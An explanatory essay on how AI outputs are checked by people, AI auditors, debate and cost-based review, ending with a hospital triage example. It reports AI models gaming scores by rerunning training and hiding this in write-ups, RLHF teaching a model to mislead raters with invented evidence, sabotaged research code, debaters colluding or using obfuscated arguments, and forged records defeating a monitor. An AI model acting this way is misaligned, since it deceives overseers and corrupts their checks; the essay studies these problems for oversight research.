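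Even with a forecast of the risk, people in government would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Tetlock and colleagues give a rough illustration for superforecasters, in which catching half of the real threats means raising an alarm in 16% of the cases where there is no threat, and catching 84% means raising one in half of those cases. Better forecasts would improve these options, but someone with the authority to decide would still have to choose between them. Harford adds that people learn from making forecasts, and cites research by Tetlock and others which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized. That is a good reason for officials to practice forecasting, even if they end up using a machine's forecast.

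The best argument for human forecasters is that long-range forecasts depend on choices that have never been scored against outcomes. To estimate the risk that someone will release an engineered virus in the next thirty years, a forecaster could start from the history of natural pandemics, laboratory accidents or terrorist attacks, and would get a very different number from each. They also have to decide whether cheaper DNA synthesis is a better warning sign than the number of people with the right training. A record of predicting elections and oil prices is little evidence that a person or a machine will make these choices well.

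The reply is right that this judgment can't be avoided, but it doesn't show that people are better at it. AI forecasters also choose what to search for and which past cases to compare. We can score part of this skill by checking whose choices of base rate lead to accurate forecasts on questions that resolve. But we have no way to score the decision that an engineered virus is more like a laboratory accident than a terrorist attack. If a person and an AI disagree about that, neither has a track record that settles it, so whoever has to act must judge their reasons.

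## How well people judge when nothing else can check them

People may be bad at judging arguments. If a forecaster argues that an engineered virus is more like a laboratory accident than a terrorist attack, it may take decades to find out whether a listener was right to be convinced. But researchers can test the listener on similar questions with known answers.

### Testing a judge of last resort

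One way to test a judge is to hide cases with known answers among the rest. Airports do this by adding the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a harmless bag and recording whether the screener notices. Screeners don't know which bags are tests, so they can't make a special effort on them.

Researchers can also have experts grade people who know less. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes a "sandwich" in which the AI assistant is better at checking facts than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. The raters stand in for people who will one day supervise an AI that knows more than they do, and the experts supply the reference answers that those future supervisors won't have.

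Both methods assume that people judge the known cases about as well as the unknown ones. Adding a picture of a gun to an X-ray tests whether a screener can recognize a gun, but not whether they can recognize a weapon that nobody has thought to add. Most of these tests are about facts, because it is hard to say what the correct answers would be for claims about right and wrong.

### Specialists on their own subjects

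AI systems now write research reports that can contain hundreds of claims, and checking one claim properly can take hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists could check such claims. The specialists had PhD-level training in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, and AI systems wrote a report on each question. They then chose the three reports they felt most confident about and checked about 40 claims in each.

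A quarter of the claims were hidden tests. For most of them, the team took a real sentence from the reports and added an error, such as an invented reference or a reversed cause and effect. The others were narrow claims that their sources clearly supported. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 tests correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the tests contained a planted error. With only 87 correct judgments, the specialists must have missed at least 33 of those errors.

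The specialists then revised their answers through a process called audit-then-score. An AI system checked the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current verdict, it submitted its evidence. The specialist decided which side had the better case, and the winning verdict became the new reference answer. Only then did the team score the AI. The first of these audits changed the results for the hidden tests as follows:

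| Specialist at first | AI | Number of tests | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The AI alone was right on 73% of the tests, and the specialists were right on 80% after seeing its evidence. They accepted most of its good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones, so they were not simply deferring to it. Two more audits with stronger AI systems raised their accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

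The process is weak at catching mistakes that both sides make, as they did on 16 claims, because a dispute usually arises only when the AI disagrees with the specialist. Only 13 tests were still wrong at the end, so stronger AI systems had exposed at least three of these shared mistakes. If every available AI shares a mistake with the specialist, no number of audits would catch it.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice, because the specialists kept returning to the same reports. But the three later audits together took only about a third of the specialists' time, and the initial checking took the rest.

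The study gives good reason to have auditors compare evidence instead of checking claims alone, but less reason for those auditors to be people, since AI systems that audited each other also produced better results than the AI being audited. Huang and colleagues plan to leave most future audits to AI and use experts for periodic checks. They would also bring the experts back whenever revisions change more than 5% of the verdicts, in case the benchmark has gradually adapted to the habits of the AI systems revising it.

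### Giving people the claims the AI is unsure about

In the Google DeepMind study, ordinary raters were less accurate than the AI overall but better on some sentences. To find those sentences, Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each one. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. Where confidence was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. For the other 280 sentences, they used a majority vote of the human raters.

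On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Combining them raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. The gain over the AI alone was about 30 sentences out of 1,918. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which slightly overstates the benefit of combining, though other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

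In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people with the final say usually lowered accuracy where the AI was better than they were. In this setup, people had the final say only where they were likely to be better than the AI. This depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, because a false claim that it accepted with high confidence would never reach a person.

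Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways for the AI to help people with the uncertain sentences. The most obvious was to show raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but on sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than raters without help. They over-relied on the AI by trusting it when it was wrong, and under-relied on it by still rejecting some of its correct verdicts.

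Showing raters only the search results and quotations from sources worked better. Their accuracy rose to 79.3% where the AI had been right. Where the AI had been wrong, it was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance. This is probably because the evidence can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the AI misreads a page about one bridge and says that another bridge's opening date is wrong. Raters who see that verdict may accept it, but if they see only the quotation, they may notice that it names a different bridge.

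When the researchers combined the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%. But some of these raters had taken part before, and practice made a large difference. Raters without help scored 75.1% on the full set in the first round and 82.7% in a later round. By then, showing raters the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. An organization that finds a helpful way to present evidence to new reviewers would therefore need to test it again as they gain experience.

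### Judging research

Research quality is harder to test because there is no answer key. Reviewers must judge whether a question was worth asking and whether the experiments could have answered it. Some of these judgments are about facts, such as whether a result will hold up, and others depend on standards that researchers in the field set for themselves.

Reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Both figures can be true because most papers are rejected. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and only 12 are the same, each rejects 12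 that the other accepted, so they disagree on 24.

This makes acceptance at a conference weak evidence that an AI can do research. If each of its papers had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could then publicize that one.

Kirgis and colleagues instead used judges who knew the research question unusually well. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade what it wrote. One question was about the personas that AI models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. For each project, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and computing power for experiments.

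The authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by how well the agent ran its experiments, but found the choice of experiments poor and the writing impenetrable. In one project, the agent tested a few possible warning signs inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signs would. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap".

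These judges were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own approach to the question, and were coauthors of the study. But some of their objections don't depend on taste. A few failures don't prove a method impossible, and a program could have found that both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Two papers are still too few to show how often AI research fails.

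The agent also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections but mixed them with many minor ones. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments. Its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the program recognizes bad papers or rejects everything. Hiding some good papers among the bad ones would help settle this. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent cited those recommendations in its final reports on both projects.

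*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) used only AI reviewers to evaluate five papers written by an AI agent. The reviewers rated the papers favorably or as borderline for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, so it is hard to know how reliable they are.

People who need a piece of work can judge whether it is good enough to use. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it expects of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

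Even when a result can be measured, someone may have to read how the AI got it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded score improvements that broke the rules. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

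Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented borrowed methods as more original than they were. The researchers found the reruns and the borrowing by reading the models' records of their work, since the score alone wouldn't have revealed either. Such records won't always show this so clearly.

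### Learning to win approval

The mistakes so far are mostly the kind a careless or overconfident colleague might make. Training an AI on human approval creates a deeper problem. The AI can learn to exploit people's biases, for example by sounding confident when it is wrong, just as a model trained against a proxy judge learns to exploit the proxy's biases.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved its answers more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

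The model learned, without being told to mislead anyone, to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried. The time limit probably made people easier to mislead, but reviewers who check thousands of answers also rarely have long for each one.

That model is far behind current ones, and later evidence about whether AI systems mislead their reviewers is mixed. The models that Owen and Bye tested recognized that their reruns would inflate the results and went ahead anyway. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behavior in their agent's records and instead found that the agent dropped its more impressive early claims when the experiments didn't support them. The studies used different models and tasks, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

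People would struggle to catch a model that cheated more carefully. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which people did quite poorly at telling genuine research code from subtly sabotaged code.

### Debate

Courts protect juries from misleading arguments by letting the other side reply. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing the same with AI. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped true claims would be easier to defend, because an equally capable opponent could expose a lie.

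Debate could also make long arguments easier to judge. Suppose an AI argues in 1,000 steps that a drug is safe, and one step is false. A person might need months to check them all. But an opponent who knows where the mistake is can say which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check.

Early experiments used human debaters. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher describes hiring about half of New York University's debate team to argue over questions about a story that the judges hadn't read. The judges were right significantly more often when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. The speaker cautions that the results cover only one kind of task.

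Results elsewhere have been weaker. Jain and colleagues tested forms of help for raters, including a short debate that presented one case that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. Raters didn't over-rely on the debate, but they did no better than without help, perhaps because they ignored it. Yudelson and colleagues found that an AI judge looking for sabotaged research did little or no better with debate than alone.

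One possible explanation is that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. The student debaters had read the story, while the raters could look up the same web pages as the AI. If so, debate may be more useful for judging an AI that knows far more than people do. But that gap in knowledge makes it easier for a dishonest debater to mislead them.

An AI might also construct a 1,000-step argument so tangled that its opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. If the opponent has to guess, it has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false step, so the judge will probably see a sound step and side with the dishonest AI. Irving says that later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants and more questions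 designed to reveal such arguments.

The pattern of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. If a judge errs at random on 10% of the final steps, honesty still wins most debates, and training will favor it. But suppose the judge has fixed misconceptions about 20 of 1,000 topics. A dishonest debater can build every argument on one of those 20, even though the judge is right about the other 98%. A debater would look for the topics that specialists get wrong, but the hidden tests that Huang and colleagues used measured only how often specialists were wrong.

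*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among the things debate needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behavior. It argues that with all of these, debate would give an AI the right training signal. Making sure the AI learns to follow that signal would require continuing to train it while it is in use, and this would be good enough only where individual mistakes do little harm.

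### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving discussed these methods for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of plans to control superintelligent AI. Most of the discussion was about scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They began by stating beliefs they thought the other might reject, and used the height of a raised hand to show how much they disagreed.

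According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signaled strong disagreement. He had recently left the AI Security Institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit working on this problem.

In a June interview with Reed (2026), though, Irving said that AI companies' current mix of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. He expects a "phase shift" when AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point. He also wants governments to slow AI development now. Yudkowsky has called for a halt for years, so the two agree that developers are moving too fast, but Irving thinks the technical problem may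 be within reach.

Irving's case for debate depends on giving each AI an equally able opponent. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the U.S. Senate could choose when to call a vote. As Irving tells it, Johnson waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber for a snack or the bathroom, then called the vote. Nobody on the other side was as good at this as he was. Irving thinks a second Johnson could have pointed out what the first was doing, and everyone else, without having to spot the trick themselves, would have seen that it was unfair and changed the rule.

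Yudkowsky had given a reason to doubt this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he argued that sufficiently intelligent systems set against each other could probably coordinate and act as one. Two AI systems in a debate might do better by sharing power than by exposing each other. Each could hold back the arguments that would hurt them both, and a person who saw only the debate might not notice. He also argued that human raters make systematic errors, which a system trained on their feedback would learn.

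The reply to the first worry, that debaters might cooperate with each other, is that training can reward each one only for beating the other, so a debater that cooperates lowers its own reward. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about debate seems to be over whether this is enough. Testing today's systems can't settle the question, because more capable systems may be able to coordinate in ways that today's can't.

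Irving himself distrusts this kind of extrapolation. He told Reed about Sparrow, an earlier Google DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with small experiments that imitate the problems expected when AI surpasses human level. For example, researchers could have a strong debater argue before a much weaker judge and see which false claims the judge accepts. Such experiments can reveal a weakness in the judge only if today's debaters are good enough to exploit it.

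## Deciding which kind of check a claim needs

A proof checker, a panel of specialists and a debate between two AI systems each work well for checking some claims and badly for others. Anyone who runs a verification loop therefore has to sort claims into tiers, each containing claims that need the same kind of check. Researchers published several sorting schemes in 2026. The schemes use different criteria, so they can assign different checks to the same claim.

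### Three ways to sort

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, grade each stage of a task as high, medium or low on four dimensions: how well someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the chain of steps is, how much people dispute the goal, and how heavily someone must answer for the result. They describe five tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Where people come in |
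|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, compiling code | Reviewing the specification and the checker beforehand |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendations, content triage | Designing audits of a sample |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Autonomous driving, agents on long tasks | Checkpoints along the way, checks before irreversible actions |
| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals | Setting and revising the goal, with AI as an adviser |
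| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, court decisions | Signing off at the end |

One task can belong to several tiers, as in Li and colleagues' example of a coding agent. A compiler can check all of the agent's code (tier 1), but tests only sample how the program behaves (tier 2). A long run of edits and retries adds tier 3. If nobody has decided what the program should do, that choice is tier 4, and if the law requires a named person to approve the release, tier 5 applies too.

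The tiers match only a few of the 81 possible combinations of grades. A translated birthday poem is hard to verify but short and harmless, and nobody is accountable for it, so it fits none of the five tiers. Li and colleagues call their profiles illustrative, and the four grades are probably more useful than the tier number.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, sort tasks by cost. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with a person's wage, and the cost of verifying the result with the budget for verification:

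| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where a company can save money by using AI and not checking what it does. Their formula for the cost of verification is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where $w$ is an expert's wage, $t$ is how long the truth takes to come out, and $S$ is the expert's experience. The truth about a compiler error comes out in milliseconds, while the truth about an investment in a startup takes years. Dividing by $S$ assumes that experienced people can partly foresee an outcome instead of waiting for it. That is plausible for an investor who has watched hundreds of startups succeed or fail, but nobody has that kind of experience with thirty-year risks of catastrophe.

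*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts checks by who supplied the specification and what a pass guarantees. At L0, an AI vouches for its own work. L1 checks apply fixed rules taken from the problem, such as "the answer must be a date", and L2 checks compare the answer with an independent source, such as a measurement. L3 and L4 checks use a formal system that can also show that nothing is missing, for one property at L3 and for a whole domain at L4. L5 would do this for every kind of claim, which Yin argues is impossible.

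One of Yin's experiments illustrates the step from L2 to L3. An AI answered that $a = 2$, when the correct answers were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirms that it works but can't reveal that 0 is missing. A program that solves for all the answers and compares them with the AI's finds the omission. Yin thinks claims about the open world, such as medical diagnoses, can't get past L2, because no formal system covers everything that might be true of a patient. A second AI model's answer doesn't count as L2, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

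The schemes classify the claim that a chatbot's answer treats the user with respect differently. Catalini and colleagues say chatbots spread early because people can verify their answers in seconds, which would put this claim in the Safe Industrial Zone. Li and colleagues would probably grade the goal as disputed, since people differ on what respect requires. Yin's levels hardly apply, because L2 and above require a truth that doesn't depend on opinion. A developer who knows what a check costs can tell whether it is affordable, but checking the user's first reaction may be the wrong test even if it is inexpensive.

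Li and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are qualitative judgments. Yin's procedure always gives the same level for the same answers to its questions, but raters can answer the questions differently. Four AI raters mostly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement), but an AI rater's agreement with Yin was only 0.43 to 0.55. No independent human raters have tried the procedure yet.

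So a person needs to do the sorting. An AI could probably grade how verifiable an output is, but how disputed a goal is depends on whether people object to it, and who is accountable for a result depends on rules people have adopted. Preferably, that person wouldn't work for the company selling the system, which has a reason to present its goals as settled.

### Six questions to ask in order

The schemes and the evidence on checks suggest six questions for someone who has to choose a check:

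1. What are the claim's parts?
2. Is the standard for each part settled?
3. Does an outcome exist, and does it arrive in time?
4. Does the check cover the whole standard?
5. Can the system influence the check?
6. What does a wrong acceptance cost?

The order matters. There is no point in waiting for an outcome, for example, if nobody has decided which outcomes would count as good.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend splitting a task until each part has a precise check, such as a unit test or a proof, before handing it to an AI agent. Splitting is a good way to find out how much a machine can check, but it doesn't always succeed. They give "design a compelling logo" as an example of a task that usually needs a person to specify what they value. A program can check whether the logo is legible at small sizes and whether it resembles an existing trademark,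 but a person still has to decide whether it is compelling. Parts that pass separately can also fail together, so "the parts work together" should be listed as a separate claim.

A standard is settled when the people entitled to set it have done so and competent checkers would apply it in much the same way. Suppose a city wants to know whether a new bus timetable is better. Some riders want shorter waits, and others want fewer transfers. A program can calculate both, but the city council has to decide how much each matters. If the standard is whether riders approve of the timetable, the city has to ask them, or at least check its predictions of their approval against what a sample of them say.

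An outcome arrives in time if it comes before the decision, or soon enough afterward that the decision can be reversed. The city can try the timetable for a month and change it back, but it can't demolish a station as a trial. When the outcome comes too late, the best available evidence is the judgment of people or AI systems with good records on similar questions, and whoever decides has to weigh their reasons.

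The checker must also be able to see the outcome. Li and colleagues give the example of a paper's bibliography, where a real reference and an invented one can look exactly alike, so someone has to search the literature to tell which is which. They prove more generally that if two situations leave the same record but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record can't be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

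Many checks cover only part of the standard, and the uncovered part then goes back on the list as a separate claim. Yin describes a program that measures the size, resolution and number of colors of images before printing, and leaves a person to judge their appearance. An item the program didn't judge doesn't count as a pass. Yin also warns against mistaking one kind of record for another. A manager's approval shows that someone authorized a payment, but not that the amount was right or that the money arrived.

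A system can influence a check by choosing the test cases, writing the specification, persuading the reviewer or training against the score. Forged records can also influence a check. Yin cites a security program that blocked every unauthorized action in a test when its records were genuine, but let 8.8% of attacks succeed when 10% of the confirmation records were forged. If a system can influence its check, past accuracy is weak evidence, and the checker needs fresh cases or a source that the system can't reach.

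### When a human reviewer is worth the cost

The last question matters most when a claim is factual and a machine has already checked what it can. A person could also check the claim, but reviewers cost money and make mistakes.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for checking entries that an AI has read from financial documents. A person should review an entry if its chance of being correct is below $1 - r - c/L$, where $r$ is the chance that it is wrong after review, $c$ is the cost of the review and $L$ is the cost of an error. The threshold varies by entry because a wrong account number usually costs more than a misspelled note.

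That rule has no separate cost for rejecting an entry that was correct. The following version adds one, as an illustration. Review pays when

$$e\,d\,L > (1-e)\,f\,K + c.$$

The left side is the expected saving from review, where $e$ is the error rate that remains after the machine's checks, $d$ is the chance that a person catches an error, and $L$ is the loss from an uncaught error. The right side is the expected cost, where $f$ is the chance that the person rejects a correct claim, $K$ is the loss from that rejection, and $c$ is the cost of the review.

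Suppose an AI reads a supplier's contract and reports that the buyer can cancel without a penalty. Such reports are wrong 2% of the time, and each mistake costs the buyer $100,000. A lawyer charges $300 to review a report and catches 60% of the mistakes. The lawyer also objects to 5% of the correct reports, and each of those objections leads to $2,000 of pointless negotiation. The expected saving from a review is 0.02 × 0.6 × $100,000 = $1,200. The expected cost is 0.98 × 0.05 × $2,000 + $300 = $398, so the buyer should pay for the review.

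Now suppose the AI reports that the monthly payments add up to the stated total, and two separate programs have confirmed the sum. If the chance of an error is one in a million and the other numbers stay the same, the lawyer's review saves an expected six cents and costs about $400, so the buyer should skip it. With these costs, the review is worth paying for only if the chance of an error is above about 0.67%.

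If a wrong total would cost a billion dollars, the expected saving rises to $600 and the review is worth paying for again. But an error rate as low as one in a million is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the buyer would need about three million checked sums with no errors.

The other numbers are easy to get wrong too. $d$ should measure how often the reviewer catches errors that the machine missed. A lawyer who finds most ordinary mistakes may find few of these, because wording odd enough to mislead the AI may also mislead the lawyer.

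Wrong rejections can be common. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports that when an AI model reviewed its own answers, it rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not become significantly more accurate. The rejections did little damage only because the model usually gave the same correct answer again. Human lawyers may be much better, but if $f$ were 35%, the expected cost of reviewing the contract would rise from $398 to $986.

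A review delays other work while the reviewer is busy, and *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this delay along with the reviewer's fee. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, an AI tool is worth using even with full review if checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when the tool copies entries from forms, but not if checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding from scratch.

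Errors in opposite directions are often not equally harmful. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In the paper's main scenario, missing a dangerous day counts as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm counts as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, someone should review a day the model calls safe whenever the chance of an error is above 1%, but a day it calls dangerous only when that chance is above 33%.

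Yu and colleagues also built a more elaborate estimate of when the model was wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but using it to choose which days to review cost more overall, 0.567 a day against 0.416, where one review costs 1. So a plain confidence score may be a good enough guide to $e$, provided it matches how often the model is right.

A reviewer can also check only part of the work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked drafts written by AI. Each lookup took three minutes, and a missed error wasted ten hours (600 minutes). A full check of nine lookups took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewers switched from checking nothing to checking everything near that point. They almost never checked only part of a draft, even though a partial check would have had some value.

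### Why the rule fails when people are the standard

The rule assumes that a claim can be wrong whatever the reviewer thinks. The contract either contains a penalty or it doesn't, so we can measure how often lawyers find it. But if the standard for whether an answer is respectful is that suitable people endorse it under suitable conditions, "error" just means that they would reject the answer. By definition, they then catch every error and never reject a correct claim, and nobody can work out $e$ without them.

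The rule can still help with the narrower decision of whether to pay a reviewer who spends only 30 seconds on each answer. A developer could ask a larger group to consider a sample of answers carefully, treat their verdicts as the standard, and measure how often the hurried reviewer departs from them. This couldn't show whether to consult people at all, because every error rate would be measured against the larger group's verdicts.

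Applying the rule requires value judgments even when the claim is purely factual. Accountants can estimate the cost of a canceled contract, but no measurement can establish how many dollars a missed medical emergency is worth. The rule also leaves out who is entitled to decide. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even if the chance that the patient would refuse is one in a million.

### Is a triage system ready for hospitals?

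Suppose a company claims that its AI triage system, which decides how urgently emergency patients need a doctor, is ready for use in hospitals. The claim has at least seven parts:

| Part of the claim | What settles it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The software follows its specification | The written rules | Tests or a proof |
| Patients it tells to wait rarely get much worse | What happens to them within days | Scoring its verdicts against outcomes |
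| Patients do better with it than without it | Results over several months | A randomized trial |
| It would cope with a new disease | Nothing, until one appears | Exercises and expert judgment |
| It makes the right trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms | A decision by those entitled to make it | A public process that hears patients and staff |
| It treats patients with respect | Patients' considered views | Asking a sample of patients |
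| The hospital may switch it on | The law and the hospital's rules | A named person's approval |

The software's specification might say that anyone whose blood oxygen is below 90% needs a doctor immediately. A program can test whether the software follows this rule for every possible oxygen reading. Doctors have to check the rule itself first, because software that correctly follows a rule with a misplaced decimal point will pass the test.

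For the second part, someone has to define "much worse", perhaps as needing intensive care within 48 hours. The hospital can then record the system's verdicts without showing them to the nurses, who decide as usual. If six of the 3,000 patients the system would have told to wait got much worse, the hospital can compare that 0.2% with the rate among patients the nurses told to wait.

Those outcomes cover only part of the standard. Some patients go home and fall ill near a different hospital, so someone has to follow up with them. Others recover because a nurse got them treated quickly when the system would not have, which makes the system's mistake look like a success. Doctors would need to read a sample of these patients' files and judge what would have happened without the quick treatment. The hospital could test the doctors with cases whose answers it knows.

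The hospital can also use the cost rule to decide whether a nurse should review each verdict. Suppose a missed emergency costs $1,000,000, an unnecessary rush costs $200, and a review costs $10, and that a nurse catches half of the system's mistakes. If "wait" verdicts are wrong 0.2% of the time, reviewing one saves an expected $1,000. Even if nurses needlessly rush 10% of the patients who could have waited, each review costs about $30 in total.

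By contrast, reviewing "urgent" verdicts can cost more than it saves. Suppose 30% of them are unnecessary and nurses catch half of those, saving an expected $30 per verdict. If nurses also wrongly downgrade one in 1,000 of the real emergencies, that costs an expected $700 per verdict, plus $10 for the review. On these numbers, nurses should be allowed to move a patient up the queue but not down.

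An accurate system may still not help patients. Nurses might ignore it, or it might mark so many people as urgent that the sickest wait longer. A group of hospitals could test this by switching it on in randomly chosen weeks and comparing patient outcomes with those in the other weeks. A new disease is harder to prepare for, because any exercise is limited to what its designers could imagine. Experts can judge how the system might fail, and the hospital can limit the harm from a failure by keeping staff who can do triage without the system.

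Better data can show the hospital its options, but people have to choose among them. If one setting misses fewer emergencies overall but more among patients over 80, someone with authority has to hear from the people affected and then decide whether that is acceptable. To find out whether the system treats patients with respect, the hospital has to ask them, preferably after they have learned how the system classified them and why.

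Li and colleagues put medical sign-off in their fifth tier. They also cite a case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for a false statement about discounted fares. A hospital should expect to answer for its triage system in the same way. The signature adds no evidence that the system works, but where the rules require an accountable person, it is still needed even if results on the other parts are excellent. A company that advertises 99% accuracy has addressed, at most, the second part of the claim.

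### How claims move between tiers

The right check for a claim can change when someone finds a better one. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, describe a user who asked Claude whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude ran a short program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781 and answered yes. The user wanted stronger evidence, so Claude produced a certificate made up of the prime factors of 474,397,530 and another number that passes a few quick arithmetic tests. When the user asked why those tests prove anything, Claude eventually wrote the whole argument in Lean, so the user could rely on Lean's kernel instead of Claude's word.

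Often a machine can check only part of a claim. Bowers and Ludäscher had Claude map 40 arguments from the briefs in a U.S. Supreme Court case about whether a woman could sue a hotel where she never planned to stay. A program confirmed that all 92 links on the map connected real entries. A legal expert would still have to judge whether the map was accurate, and the program's check had no bearing on who should win the case.

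In a similar example from medicine, Yin tested an AI on fictional patients and found that it sometimes made confident diagnoses without enough evidence. A simple handwritten rule caught three such cases, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Yin then replaced that rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use to assess suspected appendicitis. A program calculates it from eight items in the patient's record and gives a range if some are missing. One patient's range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing blood test showed.

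Yin counts this as a move up to L3, although the new check flagged the same three cases. The move seems real but narrow, because the program guarantees only that the score is right for the information in the record. A patient with a high score may not have appendicitis, and only surgery or a scan can show whether they do.

A proxy judge doesn't move a claim in this way, because it makes checking cheaper without replacing people's verdicts as the standard.

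A claim can also return to needing its earlier kind of check. Li and colleagues point out that the link between inputs and correct answers can change while the inputs look the same. If a new virus makes a mild cough dangerous, patients with that cough will look the same as before, but the triage system will be wrong to tell them to wait. A program that checks only for unusual patients won't detect this change, so the hospital has to keep recording patients' outcomes.

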